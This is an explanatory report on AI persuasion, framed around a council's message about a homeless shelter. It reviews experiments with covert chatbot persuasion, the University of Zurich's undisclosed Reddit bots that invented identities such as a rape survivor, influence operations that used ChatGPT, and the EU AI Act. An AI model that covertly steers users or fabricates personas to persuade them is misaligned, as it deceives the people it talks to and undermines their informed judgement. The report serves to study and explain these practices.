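The friendly, agreeing Yuu had a smaller effect when compared with having no second AI. People who never met Yuu changed by 0.36 points more than those who met the unconvinced Yuu, and only about 0.27 points less than those who met the friendly, agreeing one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the friendly chat, the agreeing Yuu did slightly worse than no Yuu, though this difference could also be chance. The clearest finding is that a sceptical companion made people harder to persuade.

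This matters for a group trying to agree, because an operator might obstruct a good proposal more easily than manufacture support for one. A single persona that keeps saying "I understand, but..." could slow people down. However, participants knew Yuu was an AI agent, the topic was uncontroversial, and the researchers measured what people said they would like to eat. A resident who believed Yuu was a neighbour might respond more strongly, or might care more about the opinions of real neighbours.

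### Hate radio and reconciliation radio in Rwanda

Rwanda offers a comparison from before AI, in which radio served opposite aims. Before and during the 1994 genocide, the station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much violence the broadcasts caused. Hills blocked the signal in some places, so he could compare villages that differed in reception largely because of the landscape. His data on violence came from prosecutions for genocide crimes (Yanagizawa 2009, an earlier draft).

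Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the overall violence, to the station. He also estimated that the broadcasts caused more militia violence indirectly, as their effects spread to neighbouring villages, than directly in villages with reception. People who had not heard the radio could still join in after those around them did.

The study measured whether a village could receive the station, not whether anyone listened, and prosecutions may not match the violence that took place. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* contrasts the estimate with Straus's argument that the messages became significant only within a wider context of violence. Both may be right, since comparing villages where hills blocked the signal with villages where they didn't can show what the radio added to the genocide, but not whether it could have started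 one.

After the genocide, *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Levy Paluck, 2009) tested a radio drama about two fictional communities in conflict, with messages about reducing prejudice and healing trauma. Communities were randomly assigned to hear either this drama or one about health, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative. After a year, the reconciliation drama had changed listeners' views of what was socially normal and their behaviour in matters such as intermarriage, trust, cooperation and open dissent, but had done little to change their personal beliefs.

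These studies can't establish whether hatred or reconciliation is easier to broadcast, because one measured prosecutions for violence during a genocide and the other measured norms and everyday behaviour in peacetime. But in both, the effects seem to have depended on people influencing one another. Hate radio spread violence to villages next to those with reception, and group discussion appeared to contribute to the drama's influence.

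In the conspiracy experiments, an LLM changed people's private beliefs but hardly increased their willingness to promote a theory publicly. Those results call for caution because Paluck's listeners changed their behaviour while their beliefs stayed much the same. A campaign that made a hostile view seem normal might therefore do harm that a survey of beliefs would miss. Invented personas are better suited to such a campaign than a private chatbot is.

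### Which asymmetries depend on safeguards

On average, LLMs persuaded unsure people to believe falsehoods about as well as they persuaded them to reject falsehoods. People were more willing to repeat the truth in public, though, and more of them changed their minds by a large amount when the LLM argued for it. These advantages seem to come from the people themselves. Both findings deserve some weight because they appeared with several models, but neither would stop an operator who posts through its own personas.

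Corrections also worked, even when the model that misled people had no safeguards. But they work only if someone notices the deception and reaches the people who were misled.

GPT-5.2's refusals depended entirely on how OpenAI built the model, and three of its competitors behaved differently. The sender can also leave out the accuracy instruction. However, the instruction made the LLM only slightly less persuasive when it argued against false theories, and much less persuasive when it argued for them.

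Senders who are willing to deceive have an advantage that better models won't remove, because honest senders can't invent neighbours or evidence, however good their aim. Honest senders also can't assume that an assistant without a political aim is harmless, since a polite chatbot that agrees with everyone may widen a division without being asked to.

The council can use the accuracy instruction to test its own message. It could ask an LLM to make the case for the shelter twice, once without restrictions and once making only accurate claims and including the strongest facts against the shelter. If the second version is much less convincing, the first probably relied on something that residents would object to.

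## Testing a message and estimating its effect on a real audience

Comparing two drafts can show the council what its message relies on. To learn how residents will respond, the council has to send the message to some residents and compare them with others who didn't get it.

### A trial of Message A

The council could recruit residents of both districts for a study of local opinion, tell them they may receive persuasive material, and ask everyone the same questions at the start. It would then randomly assign them to three groups, or arms. The first would receive nothing. The second would receive Message A, the open statement of the shelter's costs and benefits. The third would receive Message A with a fuller disclosure, explaining that an LLM drafted the text, what the council asked it to do, and who checked the facts. Two weeks later, everyone would answer the questions again.

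The difference between the first two arms is the effect of sending the message, and the difference between the two versions is the effect of the disclosure. If the version with the disclosure persuades fewer people, the plain one may have worked partly because readers didn't know how the council had produced it. But some residents may distrust anything an AI has drafted, however fair it is, so the survey should also ask people what they thought of the letter.

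| Outcome | How to measure it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Support for the shelter from 0 to 100 | Whether opinion moved |
| Factual understanding | A short quiz, with half the questions on facts that count against the shelter | Whether readers know more, or only more of one side |
| Hostility | Warmth towards the other district, and attendance at a real joint meeting | Whether the quarrel has calmed, which was the point |
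| Endorsement | An account of how the council wrote the message and why, then a question about whether this was a fair way to influence people | Whether residents object to the method |

The endorsement question has to come last, because the explanation could change the other answers. Residents who received nothing should answer it too, because the message can't have changed their idea of what counts as manipulation. The council should report the answers of supporters and opponents separately, since an average could hide that nearly all the objections came from one side.

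Measuring four outcomes across three pairs of arms gives twelve comparisons. If the message had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. The council should therefore publicly name its main outcome and comparison before it sees any results.

### Why a change in attitude can't show whether the method was fair

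Support for the shelter could rise by the same 5 points among people who read the council's message whether it corrected a false rumour about the cost (Message A), left out the night staffing (Message B) or invented neighbours (Message C). The rise alone therefore doesn't show whether the message misled people. As Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt point out in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, not all AI influence is bad. Even if the test finds no effect, the sender may have lied without being believed.

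The quiz helps separate these cases. If support rises and readers also know more of the facts against the shelter, they have probably weighed both sides. If they have learned only the favourable facts, the message has given them a one-sided picture.

The council could add a fourth arm by paying a small group to spend an afternoon with the complete file. This would come closer to Tarsney's test, which compares people's views with what they would think if they had all the relevant information and time to consider it. Suppose average support is 45 with no message, 50 after Message A and 54 after the full file. Message A has then moved the average towards residents' considered view. If those who read the file averaged 41 instead, the message would have moved the average away from that view.

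Even this can't settle the matter, since the invented neighbours in Message C might also move people in the right direction. A trial measures a message's effect on its readers, so the council has to use the draft and the instructions behind it to determine whether the sender hid something.

### Why neighbours may need to be randomised together

Neighbours talk to each other, so a trial that assigns residents individually can't safely assume that one person's letter affects only that person. If a resident in the no-message arm reads a neighbour's letter, the two arms become more alike and the trial underestimates the effect. If only some letters disclose that an LLM wrote them, a resident whose letter doesn't may find out from a neighbour's copy and conclude that the council hid this from her in particular. She would be reacting to the difference between the letters, which wouldn't exist if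 everyone received the same one.

Much of a message's effect may also come from people talking to each other. In Rwanda, the effects of hate radio spread from village to village, so a trial that treated spillover as a nuisance would have missed much of the harm.

The usual remedy is to assign whole streets or blocks of flats, so that the people who talk most are in the same arm. The estimate then includes the effect of their conversations. Some talk will still cross the boundaries, for example through schools and workplaces, but leaving a few streets out of the study as buffers reduces this. The council can't just send the message to one of two districts, because anything else that happened in either district, such as a burglary, could explain the difference.

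### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, a simple comparison of two equal arms needs approximately:

people per arm = 15.7 ÷ (effect size in SD)²

With n people in each arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of trials to reach that threshold, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 standard errors. Setting the effect equal to 2.80 × √(2 ÷ n) and solving for n shows that each arm needs 2 × 2.80² ÷ effect², or about 15.7 ÷ effect², people.

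| True effect | On a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25 | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | 9 points | about 120 |
| 0.10 SD | 2.5 points | 1,570 |
| 0.034 SD | 0.85 points | about 13,600 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Three arms of 13,600 would require about twice as many people as live in the two districts. If 5,000 residents completed the study, each arm would have about 1,670, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.10 SD.

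Several things change these numbers:

- **Earlier answers.** If people's first answers account for half of the variation in their later ones, adjusting for them halves the number needed.
- **Two versions of a message.** If Message A shifts attitudes by 0.10 SD and the version with fuller disclosure by 0.07, the difference is only 0.03 SD, which takes about 17,400 people per arm to detect.
- **People who don't read it.** If only 40% of residents open the letter and it shifts those readers by 0.10 SD, the average effect of sending it is 0.04 SD, which takes about 9,800 per arm.
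- **Whole streets.** Neighbours tend to think alike, so each extra person on a street adds less information. The multiplier is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of participants per street and ρ is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between streets. With 20 people per street and a ρ of 0.05, it is 1.95, so 1,570 becomes about 3,060.

The council probably won't be able to detect a difference between the effects of its two versions. In that case, it should publish the range of differences consistent with the data and not announce that disclosure made no difference.

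### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The largest and smallest effects in the table above come from a field experiment that Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla ran in the summer of 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they describe building a general-purpose chatbot and inviting 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After a four-week introduction, they randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three arms:

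- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the talk turned to something like jobs, money or taxes.
- Another 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The other 632 used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that argued overtly against their view.

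Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations on any subject. In the final survey, those in the first two arms chatted about autumn instead of about basic income.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert arm to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three arms. By the end, 60% of the covert arm had seen at least one mention of basic income, which came up in about 3.4% of the arm's conversations. Many of these mentions contained little argument. Chatbots instructed to oppose basic income often began by conceding its benefits, and the researchers counted only 44% of the arm as ever receiving an argument for the assigned side.

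Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while a single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36, or 0.49 points. The researchers treated one survey question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal and estimated that covert persuasion would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21.

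The 95% confidence interval for the smaller estimate runs from just below zero to 0.069 SD, so the true effect could be zero or twice the estimate. The result counted as statistically significant because the researchers had planned to test for a shift in one direction only (p = 0.025). Although they adjusted for six earlier answers about basic income, a two-sided test would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect this small. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that any effect was small than that an effect existed.

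### Why the covert effect was so much smaller

Low exposure explains part of the gap. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who received an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people who received such an argument because of it, its effect on them was about 0.07 SD (0.034 divided by 0.51), which is still only about a fifth of 0.36.

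The covert arguments were also shorter. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. People whose earlier conversations had more openings for the topic received more than twice as many covert arguments but were no more persuaded.

The comparison was uneven because the researchers measured the overt conversation's effect as soon as it ended, while many people in the covert arm had last read about basic income days or weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD. This suggests that some of the tenfold difference came from forgetting, although the comparison isn't randomised because people chose when to talk about money. The researchers cancelled a planned four-week follow-up because the first covert effect was so small, so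 nobody knows how much of the overt effect of 0.36 SD would have lasted.

Covert persuasion had a larger effect when the topic was certain to come up. In a pilot on the same platform, the researchers rewarded participants for discussing social media with the chatbot. They secretly instructed it either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to be balanced. The first instruction moved attitudes 0.17 SD further toward that view than the second. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and about 0.03 SD at the final survey, some nine weeks after the instructions had ended. One of the largest changes was in whether people thought scientists agree that social media is harmful. A trial that measured only opinions would have missed this change in beliefs about the evidence.

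Some participants in the main experiment sensed the covert persuasion. Those in the covert arm were more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to say that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They used it as much and trusted it no less, but were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The overt conversation produced a much larger increase, 1.55 SD, in the sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade.

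These results are a poor forecast for the shelter. They cover only basic income, which the researchers chose because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive questions. But their instruction to the model was restrained, and a company that also trained its model to persuade might have a larger effect. The conversations were private, so no participant saw a neighbour being persuaded or heard the argument again at the school gate. Residents of the two districts are already arguing about the shelter, so a message about it could enter the discussion immediately.

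### Whether AI persuasion is visible outside studies

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency now has access to superhuman persuasion, we should be able to see it working, but he finds no evidence that it is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also sees little evidence so far of malicious AI persuasion at scale, but warns that this may change.

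Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but is less confident about how much anyone can know. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

Tadepalli's argument from the lack of visible effects is strong evidence against overwhelming persuasion but only weak evidence against small effects. If a chatbot campaign moved a national vote by ten points, journalists and pollsters would notice something. Without a comparison group, no one could distinguish a one-point shift from polling error or the effects of the economy and the candidates. A shift that small could still decide a close election, as Velez and his co-authors point out.

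Attention is the most likely reason for the gap between studies and ordinary use. Simon thinks that getting people's attention is harder for an AI than being persuasive, and that shifting a view someone already holds is harder still. Studies pay people to read every message, whereas few people raise the subject in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterms.

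A campaign can pay to reach people, but much of the effect is still lost because most of them don't reply. About 5–10% of voters reply to the campaign texts sent by Vector Political. If each of those conversations shifted the voter by 0.36 SD, and the opening text had no effect by itself, the average effect across everyone texted would be 0.02 to 0.04 SD, about the same as eight weeks of covert persuasion. Reaching people also costs far more than generating text, which limits what a campaign saves by using AI. Simon reports an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

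### What real influence operations produced and who saw it

Covert campaigns offer some evidence beyond what studies provide, as long as we distinguish between how much a campaign produces, how many people see it, and whether anyone's opinion changes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has reported on several campaigns whose accounts it banned.

An influence operation can produce a huge amount of content and reach almost no one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Chinese operations that appear to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. ChatGPT refused to help one operator plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister the same month. The campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. On one YouTube channel, none of the campaign's videos that investigators found had more than four views,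 and the most popular meme they found on an art-sharing site had 108.

The same report describes an operator linked to the Russian network Rybar who used a single prompt to generate seven posts for the social network X. Six accounts each posted one of them. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. This wasn't a true experiment, since the texts differed and weren't randomly assigned to accounts, but the most likely explanation is that follower numbers mattered more than the writing.

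To compare campaigns, OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads. Campaigns that relied on fake accounts scored low:

- OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives a 1 to Chinese posts about data centres and tariffs, most of which drew little or no response.
- OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives a low 3 to a campaign around a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. In a sample of 36 of the institute's articles, 34 were copies from elsewhere. Its official accounts had few subscribers, but related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

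Campaigns that got their stories into established outlets reached more people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. One publication had almost 2 million Facebook followers, although we can't tell from this how many people read the articles. The same operators' social media comments attracted little attention.

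AI probably helped the operation get its writing past editors. In *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago such an operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. The Russian operators in the same investigation used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their bosses.

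CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that the October campaigns were rated 4 and 5, the first time OpenAI had reported a campaign it considers high-impact. In internal reports, the Russian operators described posing as an education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news site covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

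None of these reports measured whether anyone changed their mind. The Polish politician's response was the clearest reaction in any of these cases, but the politician may already have held that view. Operators' accounts are unreliable because operators want to impress their superiors, and NPR notes that the Russians took credit for events they hadn't caused. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, and the operators it catches may be the careless ones. To measure changed opinion, researchers would need a comparison group that the campaign happened not to reach, like the Rwandan villages where hills blocked the radio signal.

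## What to disclose, whose consent is needed and what the law forbids

In the council's trial, one group of residents would receive Message A with an explanation of how the council produced it. Many senders would add only a line at the bottom reading "AI-generated". Readers of a persuasive message have at least five questions about it, and they can answer only one of them from that line.

### Five separate disclosures

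| What the sender discloses | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| An AI wrote the text | Watch for faults typical of LLMs, such as fluent but invented facts |
| Who sent it | Work out what the sender gains, and whom to complain to |
| What it is meant to change | Read it as a case for something, not as neutral information |
| Whether the sender tailored it, and how | Look up the version other people got |
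| What the sender left out | Find the missing facts before deciding |

An "AI-generated" label covers only the first row. If the council printed one on both versions of Message B, residents still wouldn't know that the other district's letter contained different facts. The Knoxville text about licence-plate cameras disclosed its use of AI but not the camera company's part, which mattered far more.

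Labelling Message C "written with AI" could make it more misleading, because readers will picture a real shopkeeper who had help with the wording, not an invented one. A message written without AI may also need the other four disclosures, since a press officer who wrote Message B by hand would mislead residents just as much.

Omissions are the hardest thing to disclose, because a full list of what a one-page letter leaves out would be as long as the planning file. A sender can instead explain how it decided what to cut, name the strongest opposing point that didn't fit, and link to the rest. Readers may not notice such notes, or be any safer if they do.

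### When a group's members disagree or can't all be asked

The council doesn't need permission to send an open letter, which residents can throw away. Consent matters when a sender hides something, uses personal information, or exposes people to a risk they might refuse. But the council can't ask 20,000 people one by one, and some would say no. A vote wouldn't replace individual consent, because a majority can't agree on a resident's behalf to let an AI profile her from her old posts.

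*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions under which American rules let an ethics board waive consent. The risk must be minimal, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the study must be impracticable without the waiver. Where appropriate, researchers must also inform participants afterwards.

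Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, gives a similar list in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She counts a risk as low if people already face similar risks in daily life. She also expects researchers to get permission from whoever looks after the community, as they would ask a school's administration before studying its pupils.

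A representative can explain the group's rules, spot harms that outsiders miss, and refuse. Although residents elected the council, it can't represent them in this way when the message is its own, because it would be approving its own plan. It could instead ask a residents' association in each district and someone who speaks for the people who would sleep in the shelter. The council can listen to their objections to an open letter and still send it, but if any of them objects to something covert or to the use of personal data, it should drop the plan, since group members who object have no other protection.

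Notice and opt-outs protect people's data better than they protect people from influence. A resident can refuse to talk to a chatbot or have her details removed, but she will still hear from neighbours who did talk to it. The council can publish its prompts, every version of the message and the complaints for later review, which can improve future messages but can't undo the effect of one already sent.

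Telling people afterwards can also fail in practice. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes automated accounts, some posing as human, that gave awards to Reddit users. The researchers did not ask for consent. They thought it would be pointless to message users privately afterwards, since users were unlikely to remember the award. Instead they planned one public post when the study came out, so a user who misses it will probably never find out about the experiment.

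Covert persuasion can still involve consent. Participants in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* agreed to take part after learning that they might encounter persuasive information, though they didn't know the topic or the hidden instruction.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The best-known case of researchers not asking for consent took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider. The forum bans AI-generated comments, but between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted more than 1,500 of them through accounts that passed for people.

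The team's anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

1. An LLM screened out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the LLM saw only the post. In the personalised one, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another LLM had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. In the third, a model trained on comments that had won deltas imitated the forum's style.
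3. The system drafted 16 replies, and an LLM judge chose one in a knockout tournament.
4. An account posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes. The draft adds that a researcher reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content.

The prompts were less careful. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the prompt for guessing personal details falsely told the model that users had given informed consent. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, Willison quotes another prompt from the team's planning documents. It prohibited deception about facts but allowed the model to make up a persona with past experiences.

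The models used that permission freely. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape. Another account argued against Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

These lapses were common. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used an LLM to classify the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. In 42.9% of them the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma, and 64.7% appealed to personal experience, which no model has. Jaidka and Ahmed also report that 93.3% of comments disagreed with the poster, but this is less informative because the forum requires every direct reply to challenge the post. They conclude that platforms can't rely on disclosure rules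 alone and need auditors who examine how an AI makes itself credible.

### What the results are worth

According to the draft, posters awarded deltas to 18% of personalised AI replies, 17% of generic ones, 9% of those in the forum's style and 3% of human replies. The profiling used to personalise replies was among the most intrusive parts of the experiment, and it seems to have made them barely more persuasive than the generic ones.

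The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The team commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that later disappeared, which left 478. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%. These totals aren't directly comparable with the figures in the team's draft, which was written before the experiment ended.

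Willison raises a different problem, which is that the models could invent any life story that suited the argument. The experiment may therefore show that lying is more persuasive than sticking to one's own experience, whether a person or an AI model writes the message.

### The objections and the defence

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had finished, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators would have refused if anyone had asked, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. They also pointed out that OpenAI had instead tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's threads, without experimenting on anyone.

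Other critics asked who else the experiment had wronged. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University wondered whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. A statement quoted in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* says the harm extended to the marginalised groups that the accounts impersonated and to researchers who need the public's trust.

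The team replied that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The first point has some force, since posters did want good counterarguments. But they asked for them on a forum that banned AI comments, and none had asked to hear from an invented rape survivor. The second point explains why the team didn't label each comment, but not why it never approached the moderators.

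According to the draft, the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university says the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. This advice was not binding. Notebookcheck reports that the moderators also alleged that the committee had authorised arguments based on values but not the personalised ones.

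Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist either. Reviewers of such a plan should therefore read the prompts and a sample of the output, because a description of the method would not have revealed the problem.

### What happened afterwards

Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. It also improved its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The university had given the principal investigator a formal warning, but it at first defended publication, describing the risks as minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish and apologised more fully. The ethics committee promised to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

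Nobody clearly accepted responsibility for the experiment. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its staff or students took part. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling, but first had to determine whether to investigate the university or individuals.

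### What Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits

Reddit's rules and an ethics committee's advice bind few people outside a forum or a university. The AI Act, by contrast, has prohibited some manipulation throughout the EU since February 2025. The wording of *Article 5* contains several conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator, counts four, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* finds a fifth in the official analysis. Split into five, they are:

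1. **Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system.** This covers the company that supplies a chatbot and the council that uses it.
2. **The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.** These include techniques that people notice but can't resist, so the influence need not be hidden. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend to deceive, according to a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm DLA Piper (2025).
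3. **The aim or the effect is to distort behaviour materially**, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. Either is enough.
4. **People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.** A changed opinion that leads to no decision doesn't count.
5. **The result is significant harm, or harm is reasonably likely.**

The article covers both groups whose behaviour is distorted and groups that are harmed, and these may be different groups. For example, covert AI posts might convince residents of one district that homeless people are dangerous, leading the residents to attack some homeless people.

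The last condition, significant harm, excludes most everyday manipulation. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the Act, describes this as a sufficiently important effect on physical health, psychological health or finances. The harm may build up over time, and the sender need not have intended it. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, but it is unclear whether the article covers this.

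The ban is likely to be read narrowly. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* justifies this by the fines for breaches, which are the Act's highest, at up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. Each country decides how far to fine its public bodies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national regulator. The Act's 2026 amendment does not seem to have loosened the test, since *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a guide written after it, still lists technique, distortion and harm as joint requirements.

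### Persuasion that the Act allows

The Commission considers persuasion lawful if the sender is open about its aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people free to judge it. Such persuasion may appeal to feelings as well as reason. Under Recital 29, common and legitimate advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation if it complies with other laws.

Other laws still apply to a message that Article 5 does not prohibit. A council that copied the Zurich team and guessed residents' politics from their posts could break data protection law even if every letter it sent was fair. Consumer law also prohibits unfair commercial practices, whether or not they involve AI.

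### Rules on labels and political advertising

Article 50 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that users be told a chatbot is AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that an AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An official who checked Message A and took editorial responsibility for it could therefore send it without a label. These transparency duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendment moved some of the Act's deadlines, so senders should check the version in force.

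The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, comes closer to requiring the five disclosures. An advert designed to influence a vote or legislation must carry a label identifying its sponsor, the vote or law it concerns, and any use of targeting, but the label doesn't cover what the advert left out. Online targeting with personal data requires explicit consent, and the regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions.

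A 2018 California law made it illegal to use a bot to influence an election while misleading people about its artificial identity. Unlike Article 5, it required no proof of harm, but it would not cover a planning dispute in which nobody votes. Under England's 2011 code on council publicity, councils should not spend public money on campaigns whose main purpose is to persuade the public of a particular view on policy. An English council would therefore need to keep Message A to facts and explanation, even if it openly declared its aim.

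### What AI developers allow

Developers can forbid uses that no law covers. Jaidka and Ahmed note that OpenAI's January 2025 policy restricted disinformation and false online engagement, and required disclosure when people were dealing with an automated system. Message C would break those rules. Later that year, OpenAI barred all political campaigning and lobbying, while Anthropic, which had banned all campaign material, narrowed its ban to deceptive uses and the targeting of voters. A charity lobbying for the shelter might therefore be able to use Anthropic's model but not OpenAI's. Companies revise these policies often, so a sender needs to read the current one.

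Some developers also test for manipulation. Google published results from the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues with its Gemini 3 model. But Bengio and colleagues describe most developers' risk management as voluntary. A model can't check what a user tells it. The Zurich team, for example, made a false statement to its models about consent. The European Commission expects providers to build in safeguards and exclude prohibited uses in their terms. It also expects users not to bypass the safeguards.

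### Messages A, B and C

Message A already names its sender. A note at the end could supply the rest:

> The council is proposing this shelter. We sent the same letter to every household in both districts to explain the shelter's costs and benefits and to ease the dispute. An AI system drafted the letter, and a named officer checked the facts and is responsible for them. To fit one page, we left out the detailed budget and most of the consultation responses, including some objections we haven't answered. You can read these, and our instructions to the AI, at the library or on our website.

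| | Message A, with the note | Message B | Message C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing disclosures | None | Tailoring and omissions, at least | All five |
| Consent | Notice is enough | Notice of both versions, and consent for any personal data used | No representative could reasonably approve it |
| Article 5(1)(a), if the council were in the EU | Allowed | Probably allowed, for lack of significant harm | Deceptive, but probably allowed unless significant harm is likely |
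| Manipulative | No | Yes | Yes |

Message C might still break a platform's rules or other laws. Message B is more likely to break none of them. It contains no false sentences, a named public body sends it, and a resident who drops her objection to a shelter has not suffered significant harm, so a lawyer could approve it without asking how the council chose what to leave out.

The council can test Message B by drafting an honest note that would satisfy the fifth disclosure: "We left out the facts that people in your district would dislike." A press officer would not agree to print that note.

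## How an audience can detect covert steering

The council should disclose in Message B that it picked its facts to suit each district, but it won't, so a resident has to work this out for herself. She might ask whether an AI wrote the letter, whether it is meant to persuade her, or whether it manipulates her. The answers can differ, since Message A, the open statement, is AI-written and persuasive but fair.

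### Three questions for a suspicious reader

Whether an AI wrote a message is the least useful of these questions, and detection software is unreliable. The detector that Wang and colleagues ran on Reddit comments, for example, marked even comments from before ChatGPT as possibly AI-written. Readers who treat smooth prose as a sign of AI will also accuse neighbours who write well.

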